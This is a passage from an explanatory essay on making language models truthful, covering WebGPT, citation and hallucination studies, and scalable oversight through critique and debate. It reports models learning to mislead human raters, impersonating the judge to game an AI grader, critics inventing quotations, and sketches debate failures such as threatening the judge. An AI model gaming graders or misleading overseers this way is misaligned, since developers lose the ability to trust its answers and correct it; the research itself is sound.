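An assistant with low confidence in an answer can often look it up instead of declining to answer. For WebGPT, the early attempt behind Hilton's essay, Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write answers that cite them.

### How WebGPT worked

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the researchers built a text-based web browser for it. At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, the passages it had quoted, its past actions and part of the current page. It replied with a command to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find words on the page, go back, quote a passage or stop. It had no other memory of earlier steps.

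Nakano and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how to train neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The summary lists a search, a click on a blog about birds, a quotation and a return to the search results, and shows that 96 actions remain. The browser accepted a quotation only if the words appeared on the open page, and saved it with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

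Nakano and colleagues built the final system in three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors answered questions using a graphical version of the browser. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3 learned to imitate the commands in about 6,000 of these demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each.
2. **Comparisons.** Contractors read two answers to the same question, along with the quotations, and chose the better one. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained a reward model on around 16,000 of them.
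3. **Selection.** The model attempted each question 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score.

When a reward model chose the best of 64 attempts, raters preferred it to a single attempt 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, at 58%, and combining the two methods was hardly better than choosing from 64 attempts alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that making 64 attempts lets the model visit many more websites, and that reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's flaws more easily. But making 64 attempts takes 64 times as much computation for every question.

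### WebGPT's results and weaknesses

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, after the researchers removed the citations. The Reddit comparison is weaker evidence because many questions there get only a few careless answers.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. People's answers were true 94% of the time. GPT-3 could also avoid falsehoods if the prompt encouraged caution, but it answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT said that you might cut yourself. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it relied on a poor source and said that the power of thought can make a wish come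 true.

The researchers thought the bigger problem was that WebGPT chose the evidence that raters used to judge it. Training therefore rewards quotations that persuade raters, even if they don't fairly represent what is known. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* cites WebGPT as one sign that training on human judgments is starting to break down.

WebGPT usually accepted whatever a question assumed. Nakano and colleagues tested this with 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, writing a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. The neutral question about the moon landing was "When did the moon landing happen?", and the believing one was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The believing questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, although 60 questions were too few for a firm conclusion. Citations made the answers look more authoritative,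 so users might trust the remaining errors more.

### Why citations help raters

Judging a claim that has no source requires researching it. Nakano and colleagues thought this too difficult and subjective, so they asked contractors only whether each claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. The instructions ranked avoiding unsupported information above everything else, including answering the question. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* presents this use of references as an example of a new capability, search, making a new kind of supervision possible.

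Even so, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only 73% of the time. Much of their work also went unused, because the reward model learned from their final choice and not from their labels on individual claims.

Later research shows how hard the alternative is. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. The specialists correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed more than a fifth of the errors.

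The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI systems disputed the existing labels and the specialists decided which side had the better evidence. Some of the gain probably came from using stronger AI systems in later rounds, but the result supports WebGPT's premise that people are better at judging evidence than at finding it.

### When a source supports a false claim

A claim can be false even when a rater confirms that the cited passage supports it. Huang and colleagues point out that the source may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, therefore judges the citation and the fact separately. An answer that gives the right date for a battle but cites a page that doesn't mention it fails on the citation and passes on the fact, while an answer that faithfully copies a wrong date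 from its source does the reverse. A rater who checked only citations would penalise the correct answer and reward the incorrect one.

A report can mislead even when every citation is correct and every source is sound. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI system can find a study that supports one side, search for similar ones, and stop before it finds any that disagree.

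In one experiment, two models were given 200 questions from medical reviews, with a fixed pool of studies for each question. Every study was scored from −1, if the outcome clearly decreased, to 1, if it clearly increased. The models searched four times per question. Putting studies from one side first, rather than studies from the other, changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24.

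Xiao and colleagues estimate what the whole pool supports by starting from a predicted score for every study and then correcting it with the studies the model read:

estimate = average predicted score + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

Here N is the number of studies in the pool and K is the maximum number of searches. For each study read, p is the probability that the model would choose it at that point, and s is the probability that the search would get that far. A study that the model was unlikely to pick counts for more. Because a few surprising studies can change this estimate a lot, the researchers move it part of the way back towards the average prediction. The effect of the order then fell from 0.24 to 0.15, and the average error fell from 0.174 to 0.158. An auditor can use this method only with a known pool and a record of the probabilities, and the open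 web has no such pool.

### Poor and planted sources

Most assistants now search the web. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, combine a version of Gemini with Google's ranking system. Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report. All of these systems depend on web content, some of which is false.

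Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for news about search engines. Perplexity reported a Google update from September 2025 that never happened, and cited two AI-written blog posts. Other sites had repeated the story, and ChatGPT and Google's own AI products later described the update as real. Agreement between several pages is weak evidence if they all copied the same false story, but a model that counts them may treat it as confirmation.

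People can also plant such claims. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week. The researchers failed with most of the other topics they tried, so planting a claim this way is unreliable.

An assistant can report that a file contains a false claim without asserting the claim itself. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give an agent fabricated files and let it search the web. A judge counts a failure only if the agent's report presents the false conclusion as its own best answer. A report passes if it attributes the claim to the files, notes that other evidence disagrees, or calls the claim uncertain. Evaluators would make the same distinction when judging negligent falsehoods.

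### Misread sources

A model can still make errors by misreporting good sources. WebGPT's remaining mistakes on ordinary questions mostly came from paraphrasing or combining passages. Huang and colleagues list similar mistakes in modern research reports, such as reversing cause and effect, merging separate facts into one misleading claim, or leaving out a qualification. For example, a report might turn a finding about adults with diabetes into advice for everyone.

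The largest test of this covers Google's AI Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims against the pages the summaries cited. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. The researchers' university describes the combined 11% as an upper limit, because the software could not fully read forum posts and videos, and some pages may have changed before it reached them (WashU, 2026).

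Only 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim. The searches produced about 13 claims per summary, so if errors were independent, only about 22% would have had full support. The unsupported claims must therefore be concentrated in some summaries. Xu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the claims was largely independent of the credibility of the sources, so choosing better pages would not solve the problem.

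Oumi, an AI company, used AI judges to check whether the summaries were correct and whether the cited pages supported each sentence. The Miami Herald reports that about nine in ten were accurate. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, although accuracy also rose. These answers are true, so they don't count against truthfulness, but users cannot fully confirm them by following the links.

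### Legal questions

This should be easier for a narrower system, because its developers choose the documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that answer legal questions from a fixed set of laws. Each paired one of two search methods, matching either keywords or meaning, with one of four models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The 317 questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and a national civil code in French.

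Das and colleagues use two measures. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. The table shows five of the eight systems.

| Search and model | Claims per GDPR answer | GDPR, claim-level | GDPR, answer-level | Civil code, claim-level | Civil code, answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
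| Keyword, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Meaning, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| Meaning, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Meaning, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

On the GDPR, 1.5% of the best system's claims were unsupported, but its answers were so long that one in five contained at least one unsupported claim. Half of those answers contained only one, and a lawyer would have to check all 18 or so claims to find it.

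Both rates include unsupported claims that may be true. Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which count only claims that the evidence contradicts. Some strict rates are higher than the ordinary ones, such as 6.1% against 1.2% for the keyword GPT-5 system on the civil code. That couldn't happen if both used the same labels, so the strict rates probably rest on different ones and are of little use for estimating how many of the unsupported claims were false.

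A lawyer then wrote 142 new questions. Llama still did worst overall, but the share of unsupported claims from GPT-5 with keyword search rose to 7.2% on the GDPR and 11.8% on the civil code, and GPT-4 with search by meaning made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5 did. So a low rate on one set of questions is weak evidence that a system will have a low rate on another.

Questions with a false assumption were especially difficult. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. On the lawyer's GDPR questions, the keyword GPT-5 system made an unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to this kind, compared with 16% for general research questions. Like WebGPT, the systems tended to accept what a question assumes, even with the relevant law available.

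### Citing pages the model never read

WebGPT could not invent a source, because its browser checked each quotation against the open page, though it could still quote a misleading page. Many later assistants write web addresses as ordinary text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses cited by ten models and agents, most now replaced by newer versions. It counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The archive misses some pages, so a few of these addresses may once have worked.

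By this measure the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of theirs, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question and invented 3.5%, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not confirm this from outside the system.

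By contrast, none of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models wrote the addresses without retrieving the pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites earlier research that found AI search engines answering from memory without a live search. A citation or a search box therefore implies research that the system may not have done.

Invented web addresses are easy to catch. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that checks whether a link works and looks for an archived copy, and let three models use it to correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the check but kept giving the same bad links.

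A working link shows only that a page exists. Someone still has to check that the page contains the cited passage, that the passage supports the claim, and that the page is reliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark covers all of these steps. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that research agents link each key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions between sources, so that checking is easy enough to do routinely.

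### How search changes the test for negligence

Search makes more of a system's falsehoods avoidable because it gives the system more information to draw on. If a model without search gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure composer, perhaps no AI system in its position could have known better. The same error is avoidable for a model with a search engine if the composer has a Wikipedia page. This is true even if the model didn't search, because the test is what was feasible.

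Evaluators who compare a claim with the scores of a panel of AI systems have to decide what the panel sees. If the panel sees only the pages the assistant opened, the assistant can escape blame by searching badly, for example by stopping after one page. Giving the panel the same search engine and a similar amount of time would be fairer. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the panel should also run several searches from different starting points, since one search can be one-sided.

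A false source can excuse an error, as the manufacturer's false test report excused the shop assistant in the sunhat example. The invented Google update probably would not excuse one, because a panel could have looked for an announcement from Google and found none. A planted claim about an unfamiliar concept is harder to judge, since there may be no page that contradicts it. A careful assistant could still say that it found the concept only in a few recent posts.

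False claims about sources are the clearest case of negligent falsehoods. A system that can open web pages can check its citations and quotes against them, so nearly every invented address or misquoted passage is negligent, even when the underlying claim is true.

Search can therefore make a model more truthful without bringing it closer to Hilton's 99.9% target. Suppose a model without search makes 50 false claims per thousand, 10 of which it could have avoided. With search it makes 15, but it could have avoided 14 of them by reading more carefully or looking further. Its overall rate of falsehoods has fallen from 5% to 1.5%, but its rate of negligent falsehoods has risen from 1% to 1.4%.

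## Supervising answers that human raters cannot check alone

A citation lets a rater check a claim against a passage someone else wrote. It helps much less when an answer draws a new conclusion from thirty sources, or when the rater doesn't know the subject well enough to tell a good argument from a bad one. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer trying to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

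Training rewards the answers that graders believe, so once a model's mistakes are hard to spot, it can earn more by making them convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly, and that raters approve 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They then approve

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%

of its answers. If training makes the wrong answers persuasive enough for raters to approve half of them, approval rises to 66%, but the model still gets only 40% right. Learning the right answers would raise approval too, but that can be much harder than learning to sound right.

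It would be simplest if a model trained to be truthful on questions people can check were also truthful on questions they can't, but Evans and colleagues thought it very unclear whether this would happen.

### Raters under time pressure

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing when nobody intends it to, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came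 from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, because the students wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

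| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

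The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

After RLHF, the models invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently, whereas before it a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed every test the students wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while a wrong program from the earlier model passed 58.3% and was much easier to catch. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

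When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often, so the imperfect reward was the cause. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

The size of the effect is probably a poor guide to current assistants, because the models had 7 billion parameters and three minutes is very little time for a passage of 5,000 tokens. But many preference ratings come from people who spend less time than that, and a more capable model can make errors that take longer to find.

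### Exploiting AI graders

Developers increasingly use AI graders, which are faster and cheaper than people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured what happens when the grader is weaker than the model it trains. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was correct. They had the right answers but used them only to monitor the training.

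The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or another reviewer, and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions after 30% of training, and in almost all after 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

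AI graders have weaknesses that human raters lack, since a person would probably notice a fake verdict. But most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key, and without one, a developer using either kind of grader would see only the rising reward and could not tell when to stop training.

### How critique works

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton suggested model-written critiques and debate as ways to improve on unaided human judgment. Both assume that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. A rater who would have missed a wrong date on page 40 can check it in seconds once someone points to it.

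Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built an early version at OpenAI. Their models answered questions about a passage, such as a request to summarise a story's setting. The method has four steps:

1. **Learning to criticise.** People write critiques of the model's answers, and the model learns to imitate them. It also learns to predict whether an answer has a flaw and whether a critique is valid and helpful.
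2. **Criticising a new answer.** The model writes eight critiques and ranks them by how helpful it predicts they will be.
3. **Checking.** A rater reads the answer and the critiques, accepts, edits or ignores each one, and adds any other flaws.
4. **Rating.** The rater scores the answer with these flaws in mind, and developers can use the score in training.

Saunders and colleagues tested how much critiques helped raters, but did not train a model on the resulting scores. Raters found about 50% more flaws with critiques than without them. On answers written by the model, raters found a flaw 54% of the time without critiques and 78% of the time with them, and their average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

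Raters might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also asked people to write answers with a well-hidden flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The people who wrote the answers judged similar shares of the raters' critiques valid, 73% for unassisted raters and 71% for assisted ones. This is good evidence that critiques help, though the assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

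Models may not mention every flaw they can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model recognised poor answers with how well it explained their flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was closing.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train critics to review code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and people preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had a naturally occurring error. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. Raters had missed these errors, and their mistaken approvals were used in training.

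The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which can mislead a rater into rejecting a good answer. Contractors working with critics caught about as many bugs as critics alone and reported fewer false ones, so the contractors helped most by filtering out false reports.

### Why truth should win a debate

A single critic may be wrong, and a rater may not be able to tell, so debate adds an opponent who can reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, taking turns or writing at the same time, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Debate is zero-sum, so each debater does best by exposing the other's mistakes.

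Suppose two models disagree about whether the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. One says it does and cites an article. The other replies that the article requires an assessment but doesn't mention a registry. The judge can read one article, but could not have searched the whole law for a missing requirement. In the strictest version of the proposal, the judge settles only one small point like this, and that determines the answer to the original question.

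The argument for debate is that lies are harder to defend than true answers, because an opponent can search for false steps and a true answer has none. If so, a model trained to win debates should argue for the truth whenever it can, and further training should make it better at doing so.

This depends on conditions that may not hold. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers several ways it can fail:

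- The judge may have a predictable bias, and debaters can learn to appeal to it.
- A debater may find a flaw in the software that runs the debate, or try to bribe or threaten the judge.
- If the rewards do not sum to a constant, both debaters can gain by cooperating at the expense of accuracy.
- A stronger debater may win with the weaker case, and a losing one may complicate the debate on purpose to improve its chances.

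A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes theoretical work that tries to solve this by changing the rules of debate. One design lets an honest debater win with modest computation even if a dishonest one has vastly more. Experiments with language models have so far mostly used simpler formats.

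Another danger is that the models may share a misconception. A critic that learned the same false belief from the same web pages will not object to it. Assigning one debater to argue the other side helps, but that debater may argue badly if the assignment is its only reason for taking that side.

### What judges gain from a debate

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and could quote the story. Software marked each quotation as verified if the words appeared in it, much as WebGPT's browser did.

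Khan and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For the best setup with an AI judge, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Consultancy is similar to ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees only the model's own case.

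Khan and colleagues also tested the incentive argument by having a model write up to 16 arguments and selecting the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for AI judges on questions about Covid-19 and climate change. An adviser that was confidently wrong sharply lowered their accuracy. Debate lowered it less, but also helped less than an adviser that was right.

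Much of Khan and colleagues' result may come from the judge being unable to read the story, since a debater who can quote the decisive sentence supplies evidence that the judge lacks. They acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of knowing. They also note that training had already inclined their models to honesty.

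In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and neither had a private source. The questions covered ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). The judges answered each question before and after reading the debate, and about half began with a false belief about the subject.

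| Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, story hidden from them (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% |
| AI judge, story hidden from it (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% |
| People, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% | 79.0% |

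People improved after a debate but not after a consultancy, which left them at about 49% accuracy. Even after a debate, their accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance. Both AI judges already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so they had less to learn from the debaters than people did.

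*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates on logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. In six of the 12 debates on TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer. Another TruthfulQA debate could not be settled without outside information. Evans and colleagues' proposal to have a separate group decide what a claim means might prevent some of the errors caused by ambiguity.

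Human judges make comparable mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which people also did the debating, found that judges often went wrong because they ended the debate too early. Khan's human judges were at least good at recognising when they were unsure. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A developer could train on the confident verdicts and discard the rest, though this would leave the hardest questions without supervision.

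### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. In their version, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of the model acts as critic and may agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. This judge can see the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden evidence to reveal.

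For three of five pairs of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when they heard only the proposer's case. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from judges approving 7 to 10 points fewer of the wrong answers, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. For truthfulness, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a false answer teaches the model to repeat it.

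Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked the answer much less often after the critic responded, treating its objection as an opinion to report. Five critic-judge pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

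A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed nothing. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest the shorter sequence of answer, critique and verdict. This applies to judging finished answers, but training is different because debaters learn from their opponents and from the judge's weaknesses.

### Debate in training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early attempt to train a model to debate, using a debater of about 8 billion parameters and a judge at the level of GPT-4. After preference training, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from and used more evidence from the text. However, refuting the opponent did not seem to affect the judge's decisions, which is a problem for a method meant mainly to expose mistakes.

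Kenton and colleagues went further in their mathematics experiment, using reinforcement learning on a larger model:

1. The model writes a solution. Its private reasoning stays hidden from the judge and the critic.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a short critique of the solution.
3. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct.
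4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the model from both roles, while the judge stays fixed.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than without one, and the fake comments did not appear. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key. The two-point gain is small and took more training steps to reach. That accuracy stayed near its peak matters more, because a developer with no answer key could not have known when to stop training.

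The critic, however, did not become an honest reviewer. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, so it later rarely conceded and sometimes raised trivial objections to a problem's wording. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They cite a parallel 2026 experiment in which a model's mathematics improved while its critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

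When the judge was weaker, with no private reasoning and only 50 words for its verdict, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge, although its replies were often in capital letters and accused the critic of bad faith.

Debate training is a strange way to train a truthful model, because the same network plays both parts and so practises making false objections while it learns to solve problems correctly. Kenton and colleagues leave its effect on deception to later work. They tested only mathematics, where the final answer is either right or wrong, and expect that judges may find it harder to tell good arguments from merely plausible ones on subjects without clear answers. Nobody has yet shown that debate training reduces negligent falsehoods in ordinary answers.

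### AI graders with web access

In practice, developers use a simpler method than debate, in which an AI grader checks each claim against web pages or other documents, as in the factuality training by Wang and colleagues. This solves much of the problem for claims that a search can settle, but the remaining problem is whether the grader judges them correctly.

The best comparison of such a grader with people is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind. The study used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, each labeled by high-quality raters, and counted unsupported sentences as inaccurate. Its AI grader searched for evidence, quoted it, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict. The grader did this 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right 87.7%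 of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online raters, who could search the web, and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

People still did better on the sentences where the grader was least confident. On 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the grader was right on 60.5% and the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

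Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Showing raters the grader's evidence, reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse than raters without help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the AI in this way. Showing two opposing cases, much like a one-round debate, avoided the deference but didn't help. Only showing the search results with selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly. With this help and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

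In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved with practice, and their individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the grader's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing which kinds of help still work.

Even the best of these combinations mislabels about 9% of sentences, far more than the one claim in a thousand that Hilton's target allows. A training signal doesn't have to be as accurate as the model it is meant to produce, provided that its mistakes are random. If a grader approves 95% of true claims and a random 10% of false ones, a model always has a better chance of approval if it states the truth. Mistakes that follow a pattern are a problem. Suppose the grader also approves nearly every false claim that contains a precise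 statistic. These claims may be so rare before training that they barely affect the grader's measured accuracy, but they earn the full reward, so training makes them more common.

A grader's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy later on, as Kenton and colleagues found with their judge. Giving the grader web access makes some tricks harder, because a model can't change the content of most pages, and a grader that must quote its evidence can't simply accept a confident tone. But a model can still write vague claims or add true but irrelevant ones. Web access also gives little help with conclusions that no page states, which are also the answers that people find hardest to check.

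Evans and colleagues suggested using a group of AI graders from different developers so that their individual biases cancel out. This works only if their mistakes are independent, and models trained on much the same web text probably share many of them. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven AI judges and several ways of combining their views, but neither adding judges nor changing the method significantly improved accuracy. Panels of people did improve, from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting. When AI judges who were all alike discussed a question, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened on more varied panels, which gives some support to choosing graders that differ.

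Evans and colleagues also described a process that could gradually extend what a human grader can check. In each round, a person judges claims with help from many copies of an AI system, and the next version of the system learns to imitate those judgments. Copies of that version then assist the person in the following round. The process could also pass on errors that neither the person nor the copies noticed.

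Until something like this works, a developer who uses AI graders needs some people to check claims without seeing the grader's verdict. They should check answers from the current model, including many that the grader approved with high confidence. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 8% of the verdicts above the 62% threshold were wrong, and a system that sends people only the doubtful cases will never catch these mistakes.

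## Provoking falsehoods and training against them

A model can be accurate in thousands of ordinary conversations and still have a weak spot that a determined person can find in minutes. Hilton's second numerical target addresses these weak spots by requiring that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system fail to elicit a negligent falsehood from it in ten rounds of messages. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* states this target in half a sentence, so anyone who wants to test a model against it has to settle the details first.

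### Designing the test

The testers should be a random sample from a defined group, such as everyone who published at a large machine-learning conference in the past two years. Volunteers would be easier to find, but people who enjoy breaking models are probably better at it than the average researcher, so using volunteers would make the system look weaker than it is by Hilton's measure. Testers should not work for the developer or have studied the system before, though they may know any amount about language models in general.

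Each tester has the same access as an ordinary user and can send any text, but cannot change the developer's hidden instructions or look inside the model. Hilton's wording suggests that each tester gets a single conversation. Allowing restarts would make the test much harder to pass, because a tester with a 1% chance of success in one conversation has about an 18% chance over 20 independent ones.

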